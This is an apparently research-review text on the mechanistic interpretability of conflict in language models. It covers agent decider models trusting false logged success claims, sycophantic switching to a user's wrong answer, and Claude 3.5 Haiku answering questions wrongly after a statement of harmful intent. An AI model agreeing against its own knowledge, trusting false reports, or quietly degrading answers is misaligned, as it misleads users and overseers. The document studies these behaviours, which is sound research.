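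Patching before layer 16 of 32 had no effect. On phones, patching at layer 24 restored 60% of the observation's effect but only 25% of the claim's. In ALFWorld, it restored 72% of the observation's effect and 21% of the claim's. By layer 30, the figure for the claim had risen to 62% on phones and 46% in ALFWorld. In WebShop, patching restored 12% of a logged click's effect at layer 24 and 61% by layer 30. WebShop has no curve for the observation because the page barely affected decider-4b's choice.

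The order was the same in decider-12b, a 48-layer model built on a different base model, Gemma-4. The table gives the shares restored in ALFWorld:

| Layer | Observation | Logged action | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 7% | 4% | 2% |
| 32 | 50% | 31% | 22% |
| 36 | 70% | 50% | 40% |
| 42 | 87% | 74% | 67% |

### Weighing or overwriting

In decider-12b, the observation's share keeps rising in all three settings as the log's influence arrives, so the observation still affects the choice at layer 42, though less than the log does. If the network computed the correct answer by its middle layers and the log then overwrote it, the observation's share should fall instead.

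The percentages also don't show which source is stronger at a given layer, because each is a share of that source's own effect. The study patched only pairs whose log-probabilities differed by more than 0.2. For a phone screen with an effect of 0.2, 60% is 0.12, while for a claim with the average effect of 0.80, 25% is 0.20. So the claim could already be the stronger influence at layer 24, even though the observation seems far ahead there.

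It is harder to tell whether the network weighs the two sources. An additive network would produce the same profile if its middle layers added the observation's contribution to the scores and its late layers added the log's contribution. Patching the whole vector cannot distinguish this from a variable that combines the two sources, because it copies everything at that position at once.

One result looks like an interaction but may come from the log-probability scale. In ALFWorld, the observation added 1.19 to decider-4b's log-probability for "proceed" when the log contained no claim, but only 0.24 when it contained a claim of success. Log-probabilities flatten as an option approaches certainty. With two options, raising the logit margin from 0 to 2 lifts the probability from 0.50 to 0.88, a gain of 0.57 in log-probability. Raising it from 3 to 5 lifts the probability from 0.95 to 0.99, a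 gain of only 0.04. An additive network could therefore show the same drop once the claim had made "proceed" likely. Repeating the comparison on the logit margin would show whether the claim reduces the observation's influence.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also deleted the log's tokens partway through the pass. Doing this from layer 12 onward cut decider-4b's wrong decisions in ALFWorld from 59% to 26%, but doing it from layer 20 onward changed nothing. By then the log's content had spread to later tokens, including the question and the options, and could still reach the decision position from there. They say this doesn't prove overwriting. Information may also spread through decider-4b differently than through a standard transformer, because 24 of its 32 layers use a recurrent form of attention, which carries a running summary along the text.

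Fine-tuning gives some evidence against a general stage for comparing logs with observations. Training decider-4b on phone examples raised the screen's effect on phone tasks from 0.02 to 1.34 and cut the claim's effect from 0.74 to 0.08. When a step had failed and the claim about it was false, the retrained model still went ahead in 91% of cases in ALFWorld and 100% in WebShop, as often as before. If one stage set the balance in all three settings, changing it on phones should have changed it in the other two. But the training may instead have changed how the network processes phone screens and phone logs before they reach any such stage.

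### Two documents, one answer

Nobody has isolated a single direction in decider-4b that carries the choice. Assefa and Cho (2026) found one in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a much smaller model with 24 layers, in *Hidden Commitment*. They gave the model a question and two documents with incompatible answers, such as 1922 and 1985 for the year Ireland became independent. The model usually gave one answer as if nothing contradicted it. Even when the prompt asked it to point out any conflict, only 35% of its replies did so.

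Assefa and Cho averaged the activations at layer 13 over the tokens of each answer. They subtracted the mean for answers taken from document 1 from the mean for answers taken from document 2. On new questions, this direction identified the document used with an AUROC of 0.994, and it worked equally well when the order of the documents was reversed. Without steering, 51.5% of answers came from document 2. Steering along the direction raised this share to 74.7% with one sign and lowered it to 32.2% with the other, while steering along a random direction left it between 51% and 52.3%.

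The direction does well on the fourth test but worse on the second, which requires that the answer not yet be output-ready. In 30 items, a logit-lens reading showed a preference between the two answers from about layer 4.5, well before layer 13, so Assefa and Cho describe the signal as a "downstream commitment readout". The signal is also much weaker before the answer tokens than on them, so it may partly reflect an answer that the model has already begun to write.

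The evidence on what writes the direction is mixed. About 156 feed-forward neurons, mostly in layers 11 to 14, add to it, and their contributions predict the chosen document (AUROC 0.934). But an earlier attempt to change the model's behaviour through this small set had little effect. Assefa and Cho also did not vary how convincing each document was, so we don't know whether the coordinate combines the strength of both documents.

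Whether the model mentions the conflict depends on a different signal, which is strongest at layer 17 just before the reply begins. Steering along this signal's direction and another direction at layer 23 made the model acknowledge the conflict in 46 of 109 replies that had ignored it despite the instruction. The network may therefore have detected the disagreement even when its answer is one-sided.

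In Gemma 3 1B, Assefa and Cho found a similar direction at layer 12, with an AUROC of 0.980. Steering along it changed the chosen document in only 28 of 960 trials, compared with 2 for a random direction. Of those 28 changes, 27 went the expected way, so the effect is real but tiny. The steering setting was much lower than in Qwen (0.05 versus 3), so the two models' success rates are hard to compare.

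### The same training, different rules

*Shortcut Before Circuit* (Liao and Liang, 2026) tested whether models trained on similar text settle conflicts in the same way. It used small transformers, with 26 million parameters each, and completely controlled their training data. Each training document assigns values to items and ends with a question about the current value of one of them. For example, the item might receive the value 7 three times and then the value 4 once, so the answer is 4. Old values are repeated and the current one appears once, so "take the most recent value" and "take the rarest value" give the same answer on every training document.

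Liao and Liang trained 75 networks, three for each of 25 combinations of repetition and distance between the last update and the question. All reached at least 99.9% accuracy. The researchers then edited the test documents to separate the two rules. In the example, 7, 7, 7, 4 becomes 7, 4, 4, 4. The most recent value is still 4, but the rarest is now 7. If the edit raises the odds of 7 relative to 4, rarity counts in a value's favour in that network, and if it lowers them, repetition does.

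Networks that differed only in their random seed often responded to the edit in opposite ways. In one of the 25 combinations, the edit raised the odds of the rare value in 10% of documents for one network, 48% for another and 98% for the third. The gap between the highest and lowest networks exceeded 30 percentage points in 13 combinations. In one network, the percentage rose from 23% at step 6,000 of training to 86% at step 12,000, while accuracy stayed perfect throughout.

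The order in which the networks learned was more consistent. Many began with a positional shortcut, copying whatever value stood at a fixed distance from the end. When the answer could be at three distances, this shortcut was right a third of the time, and the networks' accuracy stayed near one third until they learned to look up the right item. They switched after about 400 steps when old values appeared 12 or 16 times, and after roughly 4,200 to 6,100 steps on average when old values appeared three times.

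This weakens the case for expecting one stage in all models. Training can favour one mechanism over another only if they sometimes give different answers in the training data. If they never do, which one a model learns may depend on chance, and a stage found in one model could be missing from another that behaves identically. Natural text separates recency from rarity at least sometimes, so large models may vary less than these small ones. Liao and Liang inferred the rules from outputs and did not look for the components that implement them, so even networks that follow the same rule might do so differently.

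### What models do have in common

Larger models show a similar progression through the layers. In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) gave four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters short programs whose names or comments contradicted the code. These conflicts lowered the models' accuracy at predicting a program's output by about 40 percentage points on average. In all four models, patching worked best at the changed words around layer 2, at a few intermediate tokens around layers 10 and 11, and at the final position around layers 23 to 26. Much of this agreement follows from the architecture, because information from an early word has to reach the final position before it can affect the answer.

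Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, found a comparable order when one of several worked examples in a prompt followed the wrong rule. Probes detected both rules in the early and middle layers, but the logit lens showed neither until the late layers. The probabilities of both then rose together, reaching 0.39 for the correct rule and 0.22 for the wrong one in the last layer shown. Each rule raising its own score would produce this pattern, but a combined variable in the middle layers could also produce it. Removing a few of the heads most sensitive to the wrong example improved accuracy by up to 11% in relative terms.

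The best evidence for a shared meeting point comes from a simpler task. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a model can find Ann by the position of her clause, by her link to the word "pie", or by a direct pointer to her name. These three signals normally agree. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) made them disagree by copying in the last token's vector from a rearranged prompt. They found the same mixture of signals in nine models from three families, ranging from 2 to 72 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-2B, the signals gather at the last token in layers 16 to 18, before the answer arrives there. When the copied vector held a pointer to a word missing from the original prompt, the model did not produce that word, but it did when the vector was copied one layer later.

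In many models, then, several signals can share one vector before the answer forms, and they seem to combine mostly by addition. For Gemma-2-2B, a formula that scores each candidate by adding three weighted terms reproduced the model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula using position alone scored 0.44. The signals also strengthened or weakened one another when they pointed to nearby candidates, so their contributions were not purely separate. However, these signals are three ways of looking up the same fact, and they disagree only because the researchers forced them to. Nobody has shown that signals from contradictory documents, or from a log and a screen, also share one vector.

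## A user's wrong opinion against the model's own answer

Language models often abandon a correct answer when the user states a wrong one. Researchers call this sycophancy, a term that also covers flattery. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found that excessive praise and agreement with false claims are functionally independent inside models. Only agreement with false claims involves a conflict between a signal in the prompt and the model's own knowledge. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) followed that conflict layer by layer and found a gap of several layers between where the opinion arrives and where the answer arrives.

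### Three versions of one question

The experiments used four-choice science questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. The plain prompt contains only a question and its options, while the deceptive prompt adds the user's belief in a wrong answer. In one example, the model correctly picks (D), helium, under the plain prompt, but switches to (B), hydrogen, when the prompt says the user believes that answer. Every prompt ends with the start of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the choice depends on the logits of four letters at one position.

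These two prompts are not enough, because only one contains an opinion and the two runs also output different letters. If copying an activation from the plain run into the deceptive run restores the answer D, that activation may have carried information about the opinion or just the letter the network was about to output.

The label-swapped prompt separates these possibilities. It contains no opinion and swaps the labels of helium and hydrogen, leaving their texts in place. Helium is now (B), so the model outputs B because B is correct. A component that matters only in the deceptive run is related to the opinion, while one that matters in both runs is related to finding a letter to output.

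Chen and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly, still answered correctly after the labels or texts were swapped, and got wrong when the user stated at least one of the wrong options. Of the questions that Llama demonstrably knew, 32.8% met the last condition. The results therefore describe how the user's opinion overrides the model's answer, and leave out the cases where the model kept its answer.

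### When the opinion starts to matter

In both the plain and the deceptive run, the logit lens shows all four letters near 25% up to layer 16. From layer 17, the right letter leads in the plain run and the user's letter leads in the deceptive run. In this step, which Chen and colleagues call answer retrieval, an answer becomes output-ready at the last position. In another step, which they call opinion registration, the user's opinion enters the same position in some other form. The lens can't detect registration, so they looked for it with patching.

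At each layer, they copied the last position's residual stream from the plain run into one of the other two runs. Let Δ be the logit of the plain run's answer minus the logit of the changed answer, here D minus B. The effect of the patch is then:

normalised logit difference = (Δ after patching − Δ in the changed run) / (Δ in the plain run − Δ in the changed run)

Suppose D leads by 5 in the plain run and trails by 3 in the deceptive run. If D trails by only 1 after a patch at layer 14, the value is (−1 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.25. The model would still answer B, but the patch has undone a quarter of the shift. The value is 0 if the patch restores nothing and 1 if it restores the whole margin.

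Patching into the label-swapped run had almost no effect before layer 17 and a large effect from that layer on, consistent with the lens results. Patching into the deceptive run began to have an effect around layer 12. Some of what causes the wrong answer is therefore present at the last position about five layers before any letter is readable there. Any threshold between 0.05 and 0.131 puts the last layer before retrieval at 16 in Llama, 17 in Mistral 7B and 27 in Gemma 2 9B.

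### Opinion heads and retrieval heads

Patching one head at a time gave a similar division. Before layer 17, a head's effect in the deceptive run correlated only weakly with its effect in the label-swapped run (0.26). From layer 17 on, the correlation was 0.85, so the late heads have much the same effect whether B is the user's suggestion or the right answer. Probes on the strongest early heads could decode the user's answer from their outputs but could hardly decode the correct one. Probes on the late heads decoded whichever letter the model was about to give. Chen and colleagues call the early group opinion heads and the late group answer retrieval heads.

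In Llama, a few opinion heads account for most of the effect. Replacing the outputs of the four strongest heads with those from the plain run cut agreement with the user from 100% of the selected questions to 13.5%. Removing a single head raised accuracy on deceptive prompts by up to 44 percentage points and lowered accuracy on plain prompts by at most 6. In Mistral and Gemma, the effect is spread over more heads. Reducing agreement to 18.6% in Mistral and 23% in Gemma required replacing the outputs of ten heads, and the best single-head removal raised accuracy on deceptive prompts by only 16 to 18 points.

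The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's answer rather than the answer itself. To test this, Chen and colleagues moved head outputs between unrelated trivia questions. A retrieval head's output made the first question's wrong answer much more likely in the second, where nobody had mentioned it. An opinion head's output had only about a fifth of that effect. A weaker effect is expected from a pointer such as "the option the user named", which refers to nothing in a prompt without that option.

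### Other phrasings, and "Are you sure?"

Chen and colleagues found that eight of the ten strongest early heads were the same as before in each of three further tests. The tests used free-form trivia questions without letters, conversations in which the user objects to a first answer and proposes another, and opinions that describe the wrong option without using any of its words. The last test is the most informative, because a head that only copied words from the opinion would have had no words from the wrong option to copy.

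Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found a less general mechanism. In three models, eight heads accounted for 69 to 92% of the answer changes that four kinds of misleading cue caused in multiple-choice tests. Their circuit played only a modest role in free-form answers. The two results may be compatible, because Gupta and colleagues chose heads by their effect on multiple-choice answers, and some of these heads attend mainly to the letter of the suggested option, which free-form questions don't have. The heads that Chen and colleagues tested on trivia come earlier and work without option letters.

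"Are you sure?" differs from a stated opinion because it names no alternative answer. Only four of the ten strongest early heads were the same for both challenges, and the correlation across heads fell to 0.27. Several of the heads specific to "Are you sure?" carry the identity of the original, correct answer, so Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it. The finding comes mainly from Llama, with a similar pattern in Mistral. Gemma changed its answer on only 0.8% of questions, which left twelve examples, too few to analyse.

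In GPT-2, heads that seemed to reject false words turned out to suppress any repeated word. The suppression reading has a similar weakness, because the first answer in Chen and colleagues' dialogues is always correct, so a head that lowers the score of any answer already given would look the same as one that targets the truth. Suppression of the most recent answer could also explain why some of these heads promote the wrong answer after "Are you sure?" but work against it when the user names it.

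Behavioural results fit a mechanism that removes an answer without supplying a better one. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges without content overturn correct answers but do not correct wrong ones. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues found a milder asymmetry in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026). Their figures for Gemma-3-4B imply that a challenge overturned about 40% of the model's correct first answers and corrected about 23% of its wrong ones.

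### What the interval between layers 12 and 17 establishes

The interval is good evidence that registering an opinion and producing an answer are separate events in Llama, and that the first influences the second. It passes the second test set out earlier, because no letter is ready to be output before layer 17.

Chen and colleagues' work does not show that the network compares the opinion with its own answer. The opinion heads carry the user's answer and almost no information about the correct one. As in decider-4b, patching the whole vector can't isolate a variable that both signals affect. The third test requires varying how firmly the model holds its own answer while keeping the opinion fixed, which Chen and colleagues did not do. They describe a bias in which the opinion is already present when retrieval starts, and retrieval then selects the wrong option.

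It is unclear whether the two signals are both present at the last position during the interval. The label-swapped prompt changes helium's letter but not its text or its place in the list. If the plain run's state at layer 14 already encoded "helium" or "the fourth option", copying it into the label-swapped run would change nothing, because both would still be correct there. The prompt shows when the letter reaches the last position, but knowledge of the answer could get there earlier in another form.

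### A score attached to each option

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, describe in more detail how retrieval can go wrong. They pair four-choice questions with a passage that argues for a wrong option by logic, credibility or emotion. In Llama-3, one attention head has by far the largest effect, and it copies whichever option it attends to. This head is in layer 17, where Chen and colleagues found that retrieval begins in Llama 3.1. Restoring only the head's attention pattern from the run without persuasion raised the correct option's probability by 42 percentage points on average, compared with 47 for restoring its whole output.

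The head's attention depends mostly on a single coordinate of the vector at each option. Earlier heads read keywords in the passage and change that coordinate, which draws the head towards the wrong option. When Sun and colleagues raised any option's score along this direction, the model chose that option more often, while random directions had negligible effects. Patching the earlier layers changed the answer, but this effect largely disappeared when they held the later heads' attention fixed. The same arrangement appeared in Qwen, OLMo and Gemma models.

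Among the candidates so far, this coordinate comes closest to a weighing stage. The option with the highest value tends to win both with and without persuasion, so the model's knowledge and the passage both seem to affect the coordinate. The coordinate controls the choice, and much of the passage's influence passes through it, which satisfies most of the fourth and fifth tests. But Sun and colleagues did not vary how well the model knew a fact while keeping the passage fixed, so the contribution of knowledge is an inference. Each option also has its own value, so the options would compete in the head's attention scores.

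This account also differs from Chen and colleagues' on where the influence travels. In Sun and colleagues' one-coordinate approximation, the last position affects how sharply the head attends but not which option it favours. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the last position already carries the opinion's effect. Word order may explain the difference, because a position cannot attend to later ones. In Sun and colleagues' prompts, the persuasive passage comes before the options, so the options' vectors can absorb it. When a user objects after a first answer, the options come before the objection, so their vectors cannot absorb it and the opinion has to reach the last position some other way.

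### The late-layer account

An earlier study, *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), placed sycophancy later in the network. It found that simply stating a wrong opinion led seven models to agree with it 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens showed that runs with and without the opinion diverged between layers 16 and 19. Wang and colleagues concluded that sycophancy emerges in late layers, where the opinion overrides what the model has learned.

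Their measurement agrees with Chen and colleagues' lens results, but neither can show when the opinion registers. Wang and colleagues' causal test doesn't show this either, because they patched Llama at layer 32, the end of the network, where any cause of the answer must already have had its effect. Their curves also fit "override" poorly, because the correct answer never gained a clear lead when an opinion was present. The same pattern would appear if the model retrieved the wrong option from the beginning and never formed a correct answer for the opinion to override.

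Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, found an earlier cause with a different kind of pressure. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 400 humanities questions, each with arguments from three other language models for the same wrong answer. The arguments lowered the correct answer's probability by 0.764 on average. Replacing the last position's state with the one from a run without the arguments restored none of that probability at layers 10 to 12, 0.289 at layer 14 and 0.668 at layer 16. So 87% of the drop was in place by layer 16, although the lens showed the wrong letter clearly ahead only from layer 17.

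That supports the order Chen and colleagues found. The later start, at layer 14 rather than 12, may come from measuring probabilities, which barely change while one answer's logit is far above the other's, even if the gap is already shrinking. Attention accounted for the restored probability, and the feed-forward blocks had no detectable effect in these layers. This is some evidence against a comparison there, because feed-forward blocks are well suited to comparing signals, though attention can do so too.

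### Does pressure erase the correct answer?

Kumarappan and Mujoo also used frozen probes. They trained a probe to read the correct letter from runs without pressure, then applied it unchanged to runs with pressure. If pressure merely blurred the answer, accuracy should fall towards 25%, the level of chance. It fell well below that in some conditions:

| Pressure on the model | Switched to the wrong answer | Probe read the correct letter |
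|---|---|---|
| Jury's arguments, placed in the model's own earlier turns | 97.75% | 1.5% |
| Jury's arguments, in the user's message | 75.75% | 18.75% |
| One user's forceful assertion | 44% | 35.5% |
| Weak, unnamed arguments with no claim of consensus | 10.25% | 88.5% |

In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) saw accuracy drop to about 5% in Gemma-2-9B when a hint from a physician changed the answer to a medical question. They conclude that the hint erases the model's knowledge of the correct answer.

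The probes cannot show that the correct answer was erased. In the runs used to train them, the correct letter is also the one the model is about to output, so a probe may learn to read the output. It will then give the wrong letter whenever the model switches, even if the network still represents the correct one. The table suggests this happened, since the probe's accuracy roughly follows the share of questions on which the model did not switch. Testing for erasure would require training a probe on runs with pressure, where the correct letter and the output differ.

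Other evidence suggests that the model retains information about the correct answer even when it gives the user's wrong one. In one of Joswin and colleagues' examples, the model's written reasoning reaches the right values for four urine tests, but the model then picks the option the physician named, which contradicts those values. Sun and colleagues trained a small correction to the decisive heads' attention that raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model. This gain on new questions would be very unlikely unless something in the options' vectors still distinguished the correct one.

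Kumarappan and Mujoo describe the change as suppression. They decomposed the layer 19 activations into interpretable features and reset the 100 that pressure had changed most. The wrong answer's probability fell by 21.9 points, but the correct answer's rose by only 3.5, and the rest went to the other two options. This is hard to reconcile with opinion heads that point to the user's answer. However, layer 19 comes after retrieval has begun, so some of the features they reset may be consequences of the switch.

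Joswin and colleagues also disagree with Wang and colleagues about the effect of authority. Wang and colleagues found that a user's claim to be a beginner or an expert changed agreement by at most 4.4% in any model. Joswin and colleagues found that the effect of the same wrong hint grew steadily as its source rose from a first-year student to a board-certified physician. They put the hint after the question and attributed it to a third person, whereas Wang and colleagues put the user's credentials before the question. In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026), moving an authority's claim to the end of the prompt raised agreement in all five models tested, by up to 9.9 points. Position could therefore explain a difference in the overall level of agreement, but not why rank matters in one study and not in the other.

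### Knowing and agreeing anyway

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that models detect the user's error and agree regardless. In twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, many of the attention heads whose output differs most between true and false statements are also those whose output differs most between correct and incorrect user opinions. The median overlap was 67%. In Gemma-2-2B, silencing the shared heads raised agreement with wrong opinions from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging isolated facts stayed at about 70%.

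Removing the heads Pandey found makes the model agree with the user more, while removing Chen and colleagues' opinion heads makes it agree less. The two studies have probably found heads on different sides of the conflict between the user's opinion and the model's own answer. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that Pandey's search would pick out heads that respond to truth rather than to the presence of an opinion, because it compared wrong opinions with correct ones.

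Pandey's results show that an error signal pushes against agreement in Gemma-2-2B. They are weaker evidence that the model has detected the error when it agrees, because Pandey averaged the signal over 200 pairs of prompts without limiting them to cases where the model agreed with the user. If the signal is weaker in those cases, the model may agree because it failed to detect the error. It is also odd that removing heads supposed to detect falsehood doesn't reduce accuracy on plain facts. Pandey takes this to mean that the heads control deference rather than knowledge, which makes it less clear that "knowing" is the right word for what they carry.

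Changes in training give Pandey's case some support. Agreement with wrong opinions fell from 39% in Llama-3.1-70B to 3.5% in Llama-3.3-70B, which differs only in its later training. The overlap between the two sets of heads fell only from 79% to 71%. The later training seems to have changed what the network does with the error signal more than the signal itself. But neither this comparison nor the ablations identify a place where the network weighs the error signal against the opinion, and an additive network could produce all of these results.

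Genadi and colleagues found little overlap between directions for truth and a direction that predicts whether a model will retract a correct answer. Pandey's explanation is that the same heads can write different directions for different tasks. The kind of pressure may matter too. Genadi and colleagues used prompts that express doubt without proposing an answer, as did the 2024 study *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, which examined the 64 heads with the largest effects in such dialogues. Pandey's prompts instead state a belief, and Chen and colleagues found that the effects of expressed doubt and stated beliefs depend on largely different heads.

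### Opinions, or any claim in the prompt

The mechanism behind sycophancy is present before developers train models on human approval, although that training is a common explanation for it. Chen and colleagues found seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late ones in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no such training. The late heads had almost the same average effect in both versions, while the early heads' effect more than doubled, from 0.051 in the base model to 0.116 in the instruction-tuned one. Kumarappan and Mujoo also found that base models gave way to the jury at least as often as the tuned versions in 10 of 12 comparisons.

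Later training changes how strongly the network uses these components. Gupta and colleagues compared successive versions of two model families and found that the final stage of reinforcement learning strengthened the effect of misleading cues in 12 of 13 tests. They then ran each version with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. When the cues were suggested answers, this swap moved the effect 61 to 73% of the way to the other version's level. In Tulu-3-8B, which shares a base model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the six layers were 10 to 15. They include most of the layers where Chen and colleagues found the user's opinion registering.

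For the comparison with the base model, Chen and colleagues replaced the user's belief with a bare assertion of the answer. Many of the same heads responded, which suggests that they respond to claims in general and not only to a user's opinions. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, reach a similar view from experiments on commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. These models adopted a false claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than from the user. When the user and such a source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer switched to the source's answer more often than to the user's. It made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the reply.

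Shapira and colleagues also removed a tiny set of weights that support sycophancy in open models. The models then agreed less with false opinions and kept most of their other abilities, but they became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. The same trade-off appears between models. On questions that mixed false suggestions with true ones, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When a credible source made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%.

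## A correct answer against a sign of harmful intent

A user who announces a harmful purpose gives the model a reason to withhold the correct answer but, unlike a user who states a wrong opinion, doesn't give it another answer to adopt. A short study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined this conflict in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's older small models. The researchers placed a statement before each of 129 two-option questions, suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer. The model answered every question correctly without these statements, but only 62 (48.1%) with them. Tests in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) show that a newer open model, Qwen3.6-27B, also changes some of its answers under such pressure.

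Anthropic asks readers to treat the study like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The study covers one model and a small dataset. But unlike most other studies of conflict, it traces the two opposing signals into a single number, the score that determines where an attention head attends.

### How a head scores each position

An attention head computes a vector called the query from the residual stream at the current position, and a vector called the key from the stream at every position it can read. A position's attention score is the dot product of the query and that position's key (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates). The softmax function turns the scores into weights, which determine how much the head copies from each position. A separate set of parameters determines what it copies.

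Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found a way to split these scores into interpretable parts. They describe the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, which are directions that a separately trained network finds in the activations. Each feature tends to be active in a recognisable kind of text. Because queries and keys are linear functions of the residual stream, the score becomes a sum with one term for each pair of features:

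attention score = sum over all pairs of (query feature's activity × key feature's activity × the pair's fixed weight) + leftover terms

The leftover terms include whatever part of the residual stream the features fail to capture.

Kamath and colleagues applied this to a question about the year World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. "Correct answer" features were active on the tokens of 1945, and another feature at the last position indicated that the model was about to answer a multiple-choice question. This pair of features has a positive weight, so certain heads, of a kind the harm study calls answer selection heads, read from 1945 and copy its letter. To confirm the mechanism, Kamath and colleagues weakened the correct-answer features on 1945 and added them to a wrong option, which shifted the model's answer.

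### Belief, late reversal or disturbed selection

If the harmful statement changed which option the network represents as correct, the correct-answer features should become more active on the wrong option. Anthropic found that they were weaker overall than without the statement, but still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases. The model got more than half of the questions wrong, so these features were not just tracking its output. That makes them better evidence of retained knowledge than the frozen probes in the jury experiments, whose readings roughly followed the model's answer.

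The answer selection heads often attended to the wrong option and copied its letter. The network can't have made those errors by selecting the right option and reversing the answer in its last layers, because the heads would then still have attended mainly to the right option.

The remaining possibility is that harm pressure disturbs the selection itself. Under this pressure, the usual pair of features still raises the right option's score, but a second pair now lowers it. The key side of this second pair consists of "harm detection" features, which are active on harmful phrases. The query side is a feature that Anthropic calls "refuse and redirect", which in ordinary text is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. The interaction between the two sides was 3.4 standard deviations below the mean for 1,000 random pairs of features in a standard answer selection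 head.

The refuse-and-redirect feature had almost no interaction with the correct-answer features, so correctness doesn't seem to be why the heads avoid the correct option. They read less from text that the network has represented as harmful, and this may affect the correct option more than the wrong one because the correct option would help the user do harm.

### The two terms in numbers

Some invented numbers show how this can change the answer. Suppose the "answer needed" feature has an activity of 2 at the last position. When the user has stated a harmful purpose, refuse-and-redirect is also active there, at 3. The right option has a correct-answer activity of 1.5 and a harm activity of 1, while the wrong option has 0.5 and 0.2. If the two pairs have weights of +1 and −1, and all other pairs have a weight of zero, each option's score is:

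score = 2 × correct-answer activity − 3 × harm activity

The second term disappears when there is no harmful purpose. The table shows the scores in several situations, along with the attention the right option would get if the head could attend only to the two options.

| Situation | Right option's score | Wrong option's score | Attention to right option |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful purpose | 3 | 1 | 88% |
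| Harmful purpose | 3 − 3 = 0 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 40% |
| Harmful purpose, harm activity 1 on both options | 3 − 3 = 0 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 88% |
| Harmful purpose, harm lowered to 0.2 on right option | 3 − 0.6 = 2.4 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 88% |
| Harmful purpose, harm raised to 1.2 on wrong option | 3 − 3 = 0 | 1 − 3.6 = −2.6 | 93% |

In the third row, the harmful purpose lowers both scores by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. So harm detection can change the choice between the options only if it lowers one score more than the other.

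### What steering restored

Steering against the refuse-and-redirect feature raised accuracy from 48.1% to 93%, recovering about 87% of the accuracy lost to the harmful statements. Changing the feature only in the queries of some middle-layer heads gave the same result. This narrower change matters because a change to the residual stream can affect the output by many routes, while a change to a head's query affects it only by changing where that head attends. Attention also shifted back towards the right option.

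The features favoured the wrong option in about nine questions, and steering left about nine wrong. If these were the same questions, disturbed selection would account for nearly all the other errors, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they were.

Interventions on harm detection had less consistent effects. In the invented example, lowering the harm activity on the right option works about as well as raising it on the wrong one. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, lowering it on the right option did not consistently restore the correct answer. Raising it on the wrong option increased accuracy to 81%, but the researchers had to steer at more and earlier layers than for refuse-and-redirect.

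Anthropic suggests that harm detection may be spread over many layers and several features, which could explain the asymmetry. Removing one harm feature from the right option leaves the others in place, while adding enough of one to the wrong option can outweigh them all. However, the rest of the residual stream also interacts with refuse-and-redirect, and the researchers have not fully characterised how. The two-term sum therefore covers only the main part of the mechanism, and some of what it omits may help determine the answer.

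The base version of the model answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statements. This differs from sycophancy, where base models already contain many of the heads involved. Anthropic leaves open whether later training created the refuse-and-redirect mechanism or extended an existing one to new situations.

### Weighing or interference

The attention score does better on the third test than any earlier candidate. A component of the network computes this one number by adding terms, including an identified term for each signal. The sum forms in the middle of the network, before the model has a letter to output, whereas the additive network described at the start adds its pulls together only in the final scores.

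Features also don't contribute to the score independently, because each term is a product. Harm features lower an option's score only to the extent that refuse-and-redirect is active at the last position, so the same harmful phrase can count heavily in one prompt and not at all in another. Products can also compare features. When Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow, they found that some heads had higher scores when the colour and the fruit matched, and others when they didn't. Replacing the "yellow" feature with "red" in these heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no. They had expected the network to retrieve the banana's colour first and then check it against the question.

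The evidence on the remaining tests is less complete. The fourth test requires random changes of equal size as a control, and the harm study does not report any. For the fifth, researchers would have to add the harmful statement while holding the heads' attention at its normal values, then check that the answer stays correct. Sun and colleagues did something similar for persuasive passages. Such experiments have to intervene on many heads at once, because heads can compensate for one another. In a name-copying task, Kamath and colleagues had to change 3 to 10% of all heads to alter the output, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the rest.

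Even a score that passed every test might reflect interference rather than weighing. Two opposing terms can add up in the same place because the network is weighing them, or because one process happens to interfere with another. Several results in the harm study suggest interference. Under harm pressure, the two options received similar attention, with the wrong one often slightly ahead, and accuracy was about chance. If the network had weighed the danger against the request and decided to withhold the answer, one might expect it to avoid the right option consistently.

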